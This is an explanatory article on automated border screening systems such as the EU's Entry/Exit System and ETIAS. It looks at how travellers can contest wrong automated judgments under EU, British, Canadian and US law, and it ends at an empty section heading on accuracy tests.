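# Automated border screening and the ability to contest high-stakes AI decisions

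## What border screening systems decide and what contesting them requires

Automated border screening uses software to check people who want to enter or leave a country. States use it at several points of a journey, from the visa application to the flight booking to the passport gate. The software compares faces and fingerprints with stored records, searches lists of wanted or banned people, ranks applicants by supposed risk and counts the days a visitor has stayed. Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024), in *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*, sort the systems in use or on trial in Europe into four types by purpose: checking identity from biometrics (bodily features such as a face or fingerprint), assessing risk, monitoring stretches of border, and detecting lies or emotions. Border monitoring relies on drones and cameras and seldom produces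 a result about a named traveller, so an individual has little to dispute.

Any of these systems can misjudge a person. Contestability is that person's practical ability to challenge an automated judgment and get it corrected if it is wrong. This is hard to achieve at borders because most of the people judged there are foreigners with few rights of appeal, little information and little time.

Some of the best-documented disputes involve simple automation rather than artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual sense. In October 2026 an officer at Marseille airport told the British novelist Jojo Moyes that she had overstayed in Europe. She had spent 23 days there in six months, and British visitors may spend 90 days in any 180. Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, a report for the consumer organisation Which?, traced the error to a trip to Portugal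 in May. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES), a database of short-stay visitors' border crossings, had not correctly logged her departure, so it kept counting days after she left. The officer warned her that she faced a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before resolving the problem. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) described the same fault in November, and Rowland's *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (2026) reported further cases in December.

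Such a case shows how a person learns of an adverse result, which authority will hear a challenge and what proof officials accept, none of which depends much on how the software works. It is weaker evidence about machine-learning models. Anyone can redo a count of days with a calendar and a boarding pass, but a risk score that a model computes from thousands of past cases cannot be checked that way, and the official who receives it may be unable to say what produced it. A missing exit record also cannot show how often a face-matching model errs, or for which people.

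### From the visa application to the passport gate

Suppose a woman needs a visa for a short visit to the Schengen area, the European countries that have abolished checks at their shared borders. Her fingerprints go into the Visa Information System, an EU database, and software searches it for duplicates. Palmiotto (2024) explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that a 2021 amendment also provides for an algorithm that applies risk indicators to applicants, although a caseworker still handles every application. The caseworker decides how to interpret any match or warning the system produces.

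Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The level determined how closely an officer examined the application. The Home Office maintained that the tool allocated applications and did not decide them. But according to Palmiotto, applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to be refused. A wrong rating can delay an application or lead to its refusal, for reasons the applicant cannot see. Software did a milder kind of sorting when European residents of Britain applied to stay after Brexit, grading their applications by complexity and passing the harder ones to more senior officials.

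Visitors from visa-exempt countries such as Britain and the United States will need a travel authorisation from a separate system, ETIAS. The EU has postponed it several times. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August 2026, and the European Commission had set no new start date, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. Under the design, software will check each application against other EU databases, data from the police organisations Europol and Interpol, a watchlist, and screening rules that describe risk profiles. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation automatically. A match, or "hit", sends the application to officials of the responsible member state, who grant or refuse it, so only approvals can be fully automatic. A false hit still delays the application and may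 make the traveller miss the trip.

When the visa holder books her flight, the airline collects a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, ticket details and who made the booking. It gathers more data at check-in. Before the flight closes, it sends these data to a national Passenger Information Unit, a government office that screens air passengers. Software there compares the data with risk profiles and with law-enforcement and security watchlists. EU citizens are screened as well as foreigners. Officers review the matches and may alert colleagues at the airport. A passenger whom the software wrongly flags may be questioned or searched, often without learning why.

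Watchlist matching happens again at the border. The Schengen Information System holds alerts on people whom a state wants to arrest, refuse entry, find or discreetly check. The software may match a traveller to an alert for someone with the same name, or correctly match her to an alert that should not exist. A guard at a passport booth can often clear up a mistaken identity by comparing birth dates or fingerprints, but will find it much harder to judge whether another country had good grounds for its entry ban.

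An e-gate, a self-service barrier, checks whether the passport is genuine, then compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with the data on the passport's chip, and then looks up whether she has permission to enter. Yang and colleagues note that fingerprint readers can work badly for children and for people with worn fingertips, including some guitarists. If the match fails, an official checks the traveller's identity by hand, so an honest person usually loses only minutes. The stakes are far higher when a system compares one face with a gallery of stored faces, because a wrong match attaches a stranger's history to the traveller.

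The EES then records the crossing. It stores the traveller's name, passport data, fingerprints, facial image, the date and place of each entry and exit, and any refusal of entry, according to the European Commission's *Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2026). Since 10 April 2026 these records have replaced passport stamps in 29 countries. A calculator inside the system flags overstays, as The Connexion's *How the new border controls work* describes. For any given day, it adds up the days of presence over the past 180 days, and a total above 90 is an overstay. If an exit is missing from the record, every later day counts as a day of presence, so a visitor who came and left in May would pass the limit by the end of August without returning to Europe.

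When the system flags a traveller, a border guard decides how to act on it. Faro Airport's passenger leaflet, *Entry-Exit System (EES) Automated Self-Service System* (2024), describes how a guard verifies the data from the self-service machine, asks questions if needed, and authorises or refuses entry. The law also requires states to supervise e-gates and give guards access to the results, according to *The European Union's Entry/Exit System*, an official EUR-Lex summary. Wrong records still cause problems for travellers even when a guard is present. One person who contacted Which? was held for two hours by guards on the border between Serbia and Romania and asked about an entry that was missing from the system.

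Lie detection remains experimental at EU borders. Polygraphs and emotion detectors estimate a traveller's honesty or state of mind, and an officer could use that estimate to decide whom to question further. A wrong estimate can make an honest traveller look suspicious, and the traveller has no document to rebut it.

### Machine learning, fixed rules and databases

The systems along this route produce their outputs in different ways. A plain database returns a stored record, such as an entry ban or a date of exit. A fixed rule applies a condition written by officials, such as a limit on stays of 90 days in any 180-day period. In machine learning, developers give an algorithm many past examples, and it adjusts its own numerical settings until its outputs fit them. Modern face matching works this way, as do some risk scores. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, defining an AI system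 as one that infers from its input how to generate an output.

In practice, agencies combine these techniques. A learned face-matching model may search a plain database, and officials may write a fixed rule after a statistical study of past refusals. The technique determines what a person can challenge. They can argue that a database entry is wrong. If a written rule was used, a lawyer who obtains its text can also argue that the rule is unlawful. A learned model is harder to challenge this way because its decisions come from a pattern spread over its numerical settings, so there is no single sentence to object to.

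Simple software can do serious harm, so Palmiotto classifies systems by whether officials use them to manage cases, flag suspects or generate evidence. A Home Office tool for detecting sham marriages, in use since 2019, simply sorts couples into green and red, but a red rating could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding.

A false positive is a person whom a screening system wrongly flags or matches to someone else's record. A false negative is a person whom it should have flagged or matched but did not. The base rate is the share of people screened whom the system is meant to detect, and precision is the share of flags that are correct. Innocent travellers are harmed by false positives in a watchlist check, but by false negatives at an e-gate, where the system fails to match their faces to their own passports. When the base rate is very low,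 as with terrorists among air passengers, most flags can be wrong even if the system is accurate by ordinary standards.

### The five conditions of a successful challenge

A traveller can get a wrong result corrected only if they are notified of it, can see the data and reasons behind it, have a forum open to them for challenging it, have a reviewer who can overturn it, and receive a remedy in time.

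Notice means the person affected learns of the adverse result and of software's part in it. Applicants the British streaming tool rated as risky had no notice, because the practice remained unknown until 2020. Access to data and reasons means the person can see what the result is based on. Moyes could begin to defend herself only after a discussion at the Marseille passport desk, when she realised that the missing exit was from Portugal.

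An open forum is an authority that must receive the challenge and that the traveller can reach. People whom ETIAS officials refuse are to get an email giving the grounds, the name of the deciding authority and the country in which to appeal, according to *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, a guide from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The reviewer must also have the power and the information to overrule the software. An officer beside an e-gate has both, because he can look at the traveller's face and passport and let the traveller through. A remedy is in time if it arrives before the traveller loses what is at stake. For example, a visa appeal won in December comes too late for a student whose term began in September.

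Research on contestable decisions supports most of this list. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of American states that gave people no notice of an algorithmic decision, explained it inadequately or told them too little about how to appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar practical test, which requires a visible way to challenge a decision, prompt and impartial reconsideration, and an explanation and remedy that make sense in terms the authority has publicly declared. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. For example, a guard's clear explanation that an exit record is missing does little to help a traveller if the guard cannot change the record.

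Philosophers have also used the word more narrowly. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that an authority revoke its decision. For simplicity, they assume a fully automated decision, and they concede that a human decision-maker complicates matters. Border decisions usually involve a human decision-maker. Huang and Grote usefully distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the result. A boarding pass should be enough to trigger a review of an alleged overstay. *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* (Frommer's) reports that Portuguese officials wanted a lawyer-certified copy of Moyes's passport and proof of exit before they would amend the data, and that she had to hire an immigration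 lawyer. If an authority demands that much at the start, many people with a good case will never get a review.

### Why explanation, transparency and accuracy are not enough

Accuracy describes a system's results over many cases, but a traveller disputes a single result. A face matcher that is right 999 times in a thousand is still wrong about one person, who needs a way to show the error. Huang and Grote treat accuracy as part of what they call justification, the question of whether an authority may defensibly use a model at all, and they assign that question to experts who examine the model's track record.

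Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that a general description of an algorithm does not show whether officials and software followed the applicable rules in a particular case, which is what a person contesting a decision wants to know. They propose stating precisely the rules the system must obey and recording the inputs, relevant circumstances and algorithm version for each decision so that it can be re-examined later. For a watchlist hit, this would mean keeping the alert as it stood on the day of the flight, even if someone has edited it since.

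Explanations of individual results are more useful, and much technical work has treated them as the key to contesting decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why they rarely suffice. Their definitions also apply to a visa applicant whom a model scores for the risk of overstaying. Let y be 1 if she would overstay and 0 if not. Let x be the true facts about her, and x̃ the facts in her file. The true probability that she would overstay, given the facts, is p(x), and the model's estimate is p̂(x̃). Officials choose a threshold τ and flag applicants whose estimates exceed it.

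- The actual decision flags her if p̂(x̃) > τ.
- The "epistemically correct" decision flags her if p(x) > τ, that is, if the true facts warrant it at the level of risk the authority has accepted.
- The "normatively correct" decision flags her only if y = 1.

She has grounds for a challenge wherever the actual decision differs from one of the other two. A common type of explanation, the counterfactual, gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would not have flagged her if her bank balance had been larger. If that seems absurd, it suggests that the model errs somewhere among people similar to her, but it does not establish that the model erred about her. Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence that bear on her own result. The file may contain a false fact that changes the outcome, as with a missing exit. It may omit a fact that would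 override the rest. Or several equally well-supported models may give different results for her, so that the flag depends on an arbitrary choice among them.

Travellers can realistically gather the first two kinds, but the third requires access to the models, which border agencies are unlikely to grant. Unlike a bank, which can observe whether its borrowers repay, a consulate also never learns whether an applicant it refused would have gone home on time, so nobody can prove the refusal wrong in the strongest sense.

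Explanations can also misdirect people who want to contest a decision. Advice to save more money and apply again, which researchers call recourse, may change a future decision but presupposes that the past one was correct. To contest the past decision, a person needs to know whether a factor such as race or nationality, which she cannot easily change, altered the outcome. Huang and Grote observe that seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different counterfactuals, and that an authority can choose to disclose the ones that suit it. Testing every combination of suspect attributes also quickly becomes laborious, since three yes-or-no attributes give seven combinations and ten give 1,023.

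### Individual correction and system correction

Individual correction fixes one person's result, while system correction changes or withdraws the system so that others do not suffer the same error. If Portuguese officials amend Moyes's record, that is an individual correction. To correct the system, the authorities would have to learn why exits are missing from the records and repair the records of everyone affected, including people who have not complained.

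Winning a remedy for one person does not reliably lead to changes in the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI in fields such as health, education and policing. Challenges that focused on specific cases could help the individuals concerned, but to change a system, challengers often had to connect their case with a wider pattern. Institutions sometimes granted small remedies while resisting large ones. In a dispute over software that set hours of home care in Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but opposed an audit of the whole system. The sample leans towards disputes that reached the press, regulators or courts, so it provides little evidence about failures that went unreported or problems that were fixed without publicity.

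An authority can join the two kinds of correction by treating appeals as data about the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends periodically reviewing recurring complaints and publicly stating how appeals have changed policy. At a border, only the authority can do this well, because a traveller cannot know whether other people's exit records were lost at the same airport.

### Why travellers have little legal standing

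Courts tend to protect people most strongly against losing something the law entitles them to. Citizens have a right to return home, and refugee and family law restrict some refusals, but an ordinary foreign visitor, such as a tourist or a conference speaker, has no general right to enter. The state is largely free to refuse these visitors, and a judge might check only whether officials followed a fair procedure.

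The traveller is also often outside the country that made the decision when she receives it. ETIAS appeals will run under that country's law, so an applicant in Seoul may need a lawyer in Lisbon whose fee exceeds the price of the holiday. Lyons and colleagues point out that cost, lack of time and ignorance of their rights already keep people from challenging algorithmic decisions in their own countries' courts.

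Secrecy makes it harder to prepare a case. Palmiotto draws on research by Derya Ozkul, who spent a year mapping automated systems in European migration and asylum. Ozkul used parliamentary questions, interviews and freedom of information requests, but rules on security, privacy and proprietary information still hindered the work. A single traveller has fewer resources and must meet a deadline. An official's involvement may weaken the traveller's position further. EU data protection law provides its specific right to contest only for decisions based solely on automated processing, and Palmiotto finds that in migration these are the favourable ones. The right does not apply when software flags a traveller as suspicious and an officer with real discretion then refuses entry.

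Even a traveller with a strong case usually misses her trip before any review ends, though she may still clear her record for future trips. Some people stop travelling instead. Their child told Which? that an elderly couple gave up visiting Europe altogether after their exits through Bilbao went unrecorded.

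## The rights to challenge written into law

The EU, Britain, Canada and the United States all give travellers some rights against automated judgments. Their laws differ most in how they treat ordinary short-stay visitors refused before they travel, since refugees and relatives of citizens usually have stronger claims. Legal analysis can establish whether a refused visitor has a right of appeal, but not how many visitors use that right, how many win, or whether officials correct the record afterwards.

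### Automated decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects anyone whose data European authorities process, including a foreigner who applies from abroad. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision with her explicit consent, under a contract that requires it, or under a law that authorises it. If it relies on consent or a contract, she can state her view, contest the result and demand that a person intervene. Lawmakers who authorise automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 largely lets them choose which ones.

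Palmiotto found that the word "solely" excludes most adverse border decisions, because an official normally makes the refusal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this exclusion in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A German bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether the applicant would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

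Border screening often divides the work in the same way, with one body producing a flag and another deciding what to do about it. A lawyer could therefore argue that a flag is itself the decision if consular officers draw strongly on it. She would need evidence of how often officers depart from the flag, which the government holds. The government could reply that the law authorises the profiling and forbids officials from automatically refusing anyone because of it. SCHUFA concerned private lending and does not settle that dispute.

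Dun and Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit firm had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The firm could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the competing interests.

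That kind of explanation is a counterfactual, which, as Freiesleben and colleagues argued, does not establish that the model was wrong about the person. States may also restrict access by law to protect interests such as public security. When authorities process data to detect crime, as they do with airline bookings, a separate directive lets them withhold it, though the traveller can ask the data protection authority to check it for her.

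### Correcting a stored record

The right to correct inaccurate data applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so it helps in many cases that Article 22 does not cover. The EU's 2017 regulation on the EES gives travellers this right over their entry and exit records. A traveller may send her request to any member state that uses the system, and the authorities must reply within 45 days. If another state is responsible for the record, the officials who receive the request may need to contact that state, and have seven days to do so. An authority that rejects the request must explain why in writing and tell her how to challenge the rejection before a court or another competent body. Under the regulation, Moyes could have asked French officials to pursue the missing record of the exit from Portugal.

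Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for border checks, officials may presume that a visitor overstayed if her permitted stay has ended and the EES shows no exit. She can rebut the presumption with any credible evidence, and the code gives transport tickets as an example. This standard is easier to meet than a demand for a lawyer-certified passport copy, which Portuguese officials reportedly wanted from Moyes. However, a reply after 45 days is too late for someone whose flight leaves next week.

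Visa applicants have similar rights over their data in the Visa Information System, with a deadline of one month. Karaiskou and Vavoula report in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that between September 2011 and December 2015 foreigners made only a few dozen requests to see their data, and even fewer to correct or delete it. The low number is partly because the system was still being rolled out. But when the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed about 570 visa applicants, only 11 per cent said they had been told on the application form how authorities would process their data. Applicants may also fear that a complaint will count against their next application.

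### What the AI Act adds at borders

The AI Act of 2024 places duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* explains with examples which border uses belong in that class:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- software that assesses the security, migration or health risk a person poses;
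- software that helps officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- software that detects, recognises or identifies people, other than by checking travel documents.

A system that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying is high-risk, but one that forecasts migration from aggregate data without identifying anyone is not.

The Commission also considers a combination that resembles the design of ETIAS. An AI system finds patterns in the past overstays of whole groups, and a plain rule-based program applies those patterns to named travellers. Neither part would be high-risk alone, but the Commission treats them as high-risk together. Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that the laws on the EU's border databases never use the term AI, so travellers cannot tell from them whether the AI Act applies. The Commission's guidance helps with this problem. They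 also cite an unpublished 2022 report in which eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, foresees AI tools searching records of overstays and refusals for common characteristics. Statewatch's *Cop out*, a critical study of the Act's security exemptions, likewise describes eu-LISA as building tools to profile travellers.

Under the Act, an authority that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about a person must generally tell her so. Article 86 lets her ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR because it still applies when an official is involved in the decision. But it does not give her a new hearing, and other EU or national law can restrict the explanation. She may also complain to the authority that supervises AI products if she believes someone has broken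 the Act.

Two exceptions weaken these protections at borders. Normally, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a camera picking a face out of a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. States may drop that requirement in migration and border control if their law or EU law considers it disproportionate. The Act also creates a public register of high-risk systems, but border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Authorities need not include a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. The first exception lets states drop a check that might catch a false match, and the second makes it harder for outside organisations to find a faulty system and press for its correction. Ibsais (2025) argues in a law journal that the border exemptions could worsen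 discrimination against refugees and asylum seekers. This prediction is based on the text of the Act, because the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems through an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in migration, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Duties for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so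 it will probably do little for travellers before December 2027.

AI components of large EU databases have a later compliance date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*, those that enter service before 2 August 2027 need not comply until 31 December 2030. The rule covers the EES, ETIAS, the Visa Information System and the Schengen Information System. Other high-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030. ETIAS has been delayed repeatedly. If its screening software entered service only after 2 December 2027, neither grace period would seem to cover it, and any AI in it would have to comply from the first day.

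### How ETIAS will handle an application

ETIAS still has no launch date. In August 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed the delay to technical failures in the EES and reported that eu-LISA's management board would discuss a revised plan in September. In mid-October, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported a further delay, again because of the EES. The application site was not open, and investigators had found more than 150 fraudulent websites aimed at travellers. Because no applicant has yet received an ETIAS refusal, everything known about its remedies comes from legal texts.

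The consolidated 2019 version of the ETIAS Regulation (European Union, 2019) sets out the main steps, though the EU has amended the Regulation since. A nurse in Seoul who wanted to visit Lisbon would fill in an online form with her identity, passport, education, occupation and first intended country, and answer questions about criminal convictions, travel to conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. The fee is to be €20, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*.

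Software then searches EU and police databases for a lost or stolen passport, an arrest warrant, an entry ban, a refused visa and an earlier ETIAS refusal. It also checks whether the EES has ever reported the traveller as an overstayer. If an airport failed to record the traveller's exit two years ago and nobody corrected the record, that error can produce a hit. The software also searches the ETIAS watchlist, which contains people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime and people whom authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit such crimes. Europol and the member states must review their entries on this list at least once a year.

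Finally, the software compares her with the screening rules, which are profiles built from age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. A profile may not rest solely on sex or age, and may not use information revealing race, religion or political opinion. The regulation does not forbid profiles based solely on nationality. The European Commission specifies the risks, relying partly on EES statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying in particular groups, and must review those risks at least every six months. Officials at Frontex, the EU's border agency, then write the profiles. If many exits go unrecorded at airports popular with one nationality, the statistics will make its members seem to overstay more often than they do.

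If the software finds nothing, it issues an authorisation valid for three years or until the passport expires. If it finds a hit, the ETIAS Central Unit, an office within Frontex, has 12 hours to verify it. If the data belong to someone else, the unit deletes the false hit and, if no other hit remains, the software issues the authorisation. The traveller does not have to do anything to correct the mistaken identity. This check does much less against a false positive from a screening rule, because it only confirms that the nurse fits the profile and does not establish whether she poses a risk.

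A confirmed hit goes to the national unit of one member state, usually the country that supplied the matching data. If no country supplied data, as when a screening rule produced the hit, the case goes to the country where the applicant first intends to stay. A Polish entry could therefore send the nurse's application to Poland's unit, although she never planned to visit Poland. The national unit must refuse her if the Schengen Information System lists her passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains a ban on her entry. For other hits, its staff must assess her individually and may never refuse her automatically because of a screening rule.

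The unit may ask her for more documents, which she must supply within ten days, and in exceptional cases may interview her at a consulate or by video. If other member states supplied matching data, those states have 60 hours to give an opinion. A state that does not reply is treated as approving, but a single negative opinion obliges the responsible state to refuse. A negative opinion from Europol does not bind the responsible state, though its officials must record why they disagreed. A decision is normally due within 96 hours of the application, with extensions for documents and interviews.

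Officials may also approve her but attach a flag recommending a closer check at the border. Only border authorities can see this flag, so she would not know why a guard had singled her out. A different flag can help her by recording that officials have already examined a hit and found it false.

If the unit refuses an applicant, the refusal email must also state the deadline for an appeal in the refusing country, and information about the appeal procedure must be in an official language of the applicant's own country. A refused applicant may apply again. A member state may still issue a limited authorisation on humanitarian grounds, in the national interest or because of international obligations, usually for its own territory and for no more than 90 days.

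For foreign relatives of EU citizens who have free movement rights, the software does not search for past overstays or apply the screening rules on irregular migration, and officials may not refuse them as a migration risk. Their legal entitlement limits what the software may examine, which protects them from some errors before they need to appeal.

### Gaps in the reasons given to applicants

Karaiskou and Vavoula accept that these remedies look fairly complete on paper, but argue that applicants will often lack the information needed to use them. The public information required by the regulation covers checks against databases but not automated decisions or profiling, so a refused applicant may not realise that a profile played any part. The refusal form offers a fixed list of grounds. Some are very broad, such as posing an "illegal immigration risk", which gives the official's conclusion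 without the facts that led to it.

The Court of Justice has already rejected summary reasons of this kind. In R.N.N.S. and K.A. (2020), a case about two refused visas, it held that officials must give the essence of their reasons as well as the applicable ground. The EU then improved the ETIAS form, which now identifies two kinds of hit from the Schengen Information System and names any member state whose negative opinion caused the refusal. Officials must also fill in a text box with facts and further reasoning. Karaiskou and Vavoula's criticism is weaker if officials use the box to give a specific account of the nurse's circumstances, which she could then contest, than if they only repeat the ground.

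Data rights cannot fill this gap when a screening rule causes the refusal. If the hit came from another person's entry ban, the nurse can prove her identity and have the match removed. But if she fits a profile, her age, nationality and job are probably all correct, so she has nothing to rectify. She would have to challenge the inference from those facts to the supposed risk, but the rules behind it will remain secret and, as Karaiskou and Vavoula write, may be "completely opaque to the persons affected by them". Officials must assess her individually, but the regulation does not specify which facts they should consider.

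The visa form is even weaker. It has 17 boxes for grounds of refusal, and the EU did not adapt the form when it introduced profiling for visas. After an adverse profile match, officials could use four of the grounds, including doubts about whether the applicant will leave on time. The form has space for additional remarks, but Karaiskou and Vavoula find no apparent duty to use it.

R.N.N.S. and K.A. also established that when a country refuses a visa because another member state objected, its courts cannot decide whether the objection was justified. The applicant has to challenge the objection in the country that raised it. ETIAS refusals can likewise rest on another member state's negative opinion, in which case the responsible state need not record its own reasons. If courts apply the same rule to ETIAS, an applicant might need lawyers in two countries to contest one refusal.

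Applicants can request corrections to their data more conveniently in ETIAS than in the older databases, where they have to deal with national authorities. ETIAS applicants may write to either the Central Unit or the national unit, and must get an answer within 30 days. Karaiskou and Vavoula fear that a busy Central Unit will just pass requests on, and they find it unclear how an applicant would challenge its refusal to correct an entry. They want guidelines dividing the work between the units. They also propose that officials name the database and the country behind a data match in any refusal, and explain a profile hit in plain language even when they withhold the exact indicators. The Court of Justice has similarly required, for passenger data, that travellers be able to understand how the screening criteria work.

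### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain removed most appeals against visa refusals between 2013 and 2015. A refused applicant can generally appeal to a tribunal only if the Home Office has refused a human rights or protection claim or a claim under the post-Brexit settlement rules. Some workers and students can ask for an administrative review, in which another official looks for casework errors. An ordinary tourist has neither option but can apply again or seek judicial review, which requires a judge's permission and normally has a three-month filing deadline. Britain's Electronic Travel Authorisation, which is already in operation and is a counterpart to ETIAS, carries no right of appeal, and a person refused one has to apply for a visa instead.

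The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It allows automated decisions more widely, but sets tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as biometrics. When an organisation makes a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement", it must inform the person, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow her to contest the result. A visa applicant whose caseworker merely approved a software rating could argue that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, and the Act makes the extent of profiling relevant to that question. However, ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. A separate immigration exemption lets the Home Office withhold personal data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Applicants keep the right to correct their data, but that right is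 hard to use when they cannot see the entry that is wrong.

Canada regulates automation more directly. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it avoids the problem of "solely" automated decisions. Departments must publish an assessment that assigns each system one of four impact levels. They must tell people in advance that automation will be used, explain the decision afterwards and inform them of any recourse. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive does not cover national security systems, and it creates no new appeal.

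A refused visitor's usual recourse is the Federal Court. She must first apply to the court for leave, within 15 days of learning of a decision made in Canada or 60 days for one made abroad. A judge normally decides on leave from the papers, and the visitor cannot appeal a refusal. If she gets a hearing, the court considers whether the officer's decision was reasonable and, if it was not, usually sends the case to a different officer. Canadian judges have reviewed software-assisted visa refusals under this procedure.

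The United States gives refused visitors the least access to courts. Under the doctrine of consular non-reviewability, judges generally will not examine a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), the Supreme Court allowed limited review when a refusal burdens an American citizen's constitutional rights, but the government need only give a reason that is legitimate on its face and offered in good faith. In Department of State v. Muñoz (2024), the court held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted to the country, so citizens cannot obtain review on that ground. Congress has also barred courts from reviewing refusals under ESTA, the travel authorisation for the visa waiver programme. Visitors who travel under the programme give up most rights to contest a refusal of entry at the airport.

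Federal rules on AI offer an administrative alternative. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs policy across federal agencies, issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. Agencies must give people affected by such decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", which leaves agencies considerable discretion. Officials can also waive the requirements, and national security systems are exempt. The memorandum instructs agencies but does not give a refused traveller a right to go to court.

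The table sets these rules against the five conditions for an ordinary short-stay visitor.

| Condition | EU | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Refusal on a standard form; profiling may go unmentioned | Written refusal; notice of significant fully automated decisions | Written refusal; advance notice of automation | Notice of refusal; legal ground may be withheld in crime and security cases |
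| Data and reasons | Access to data and the essence of the reasons, with security limits | Reasons for refusal; access subject to the immigration exemption | Explanation under the directive; access to the file on request, with exceptions | Visa records confidential by law |
| Open forum | Appeal in the refusing state | Judicial review, with permission | Judicial review, with leave | Almost no court review |
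| Reviewer able to overturn | Depends partly on national law | Court can quash the refusal, but rarely decides the application | Court can set aside the refusal and order a new decision | Mainly officials in the same agency |
| Remedy in time | 30 days for ETIAS data and 45 for EES data; no common deadline for deciding appeals | No guaranteed date for an outcome | Short filing deadlines; no guaranteed date for an outcome | No guaranteed date; a new application is often the only route |

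### Why governments restrict disclosure and appeal

Governments argue that disclosure would help people evade screening. If officials published a profile combining an occupation, a city and an age range, an applicant could alter her answers to avoid it. Revealing a watchlist entry could warn a suspect or expose an informant, and a foreign government that supplied the information might stop sharing intelligence. These are good reasons to keep some details secret, but weaker reasons to hide that a profile was used at all, because that fact alone would do little to help an applicant evade it.

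Courts can also examine material that the applicant is not allowed to see. In the Austrian credit case, this arrangement covers trade secrets. In Canadian immigration cases, a judge can consider information whose release would endanger national security and may appoint a special advocate to protect the applicant's interests. The applicant still cannot answer an undisclosed allegation, but the judge can test whether the government's evidence supports it. Karaiskou and Vavoula would limit this secrecy to genuine state security matters, such as profiling for terrorism, rather than allow it for every claim about public safety.

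Governments also defend limits on appeals by pointing to sovereignty and cost. American courts treat admission as a matter for Congress and the president. Governments handle millions of applications, so appeals from even a small share of applicants could occupy many judges with disputes about short holidays. When Britain abolished appeals for family visitors in 2013, ministers argued that a new application was quicker and cheaper.

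That is often true when the applicant forgot a bank statement or can now supply a better document. Reapplying does not help someone refused because of a false record or a secret profile, since the same data will produce the same hit. Under ETIAS, a second application may start in a worse position. An earlier refusal cannot automatically lead to a new one, but the software will search for it and report it as another hit.

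## Accuracy tests and what they leave out

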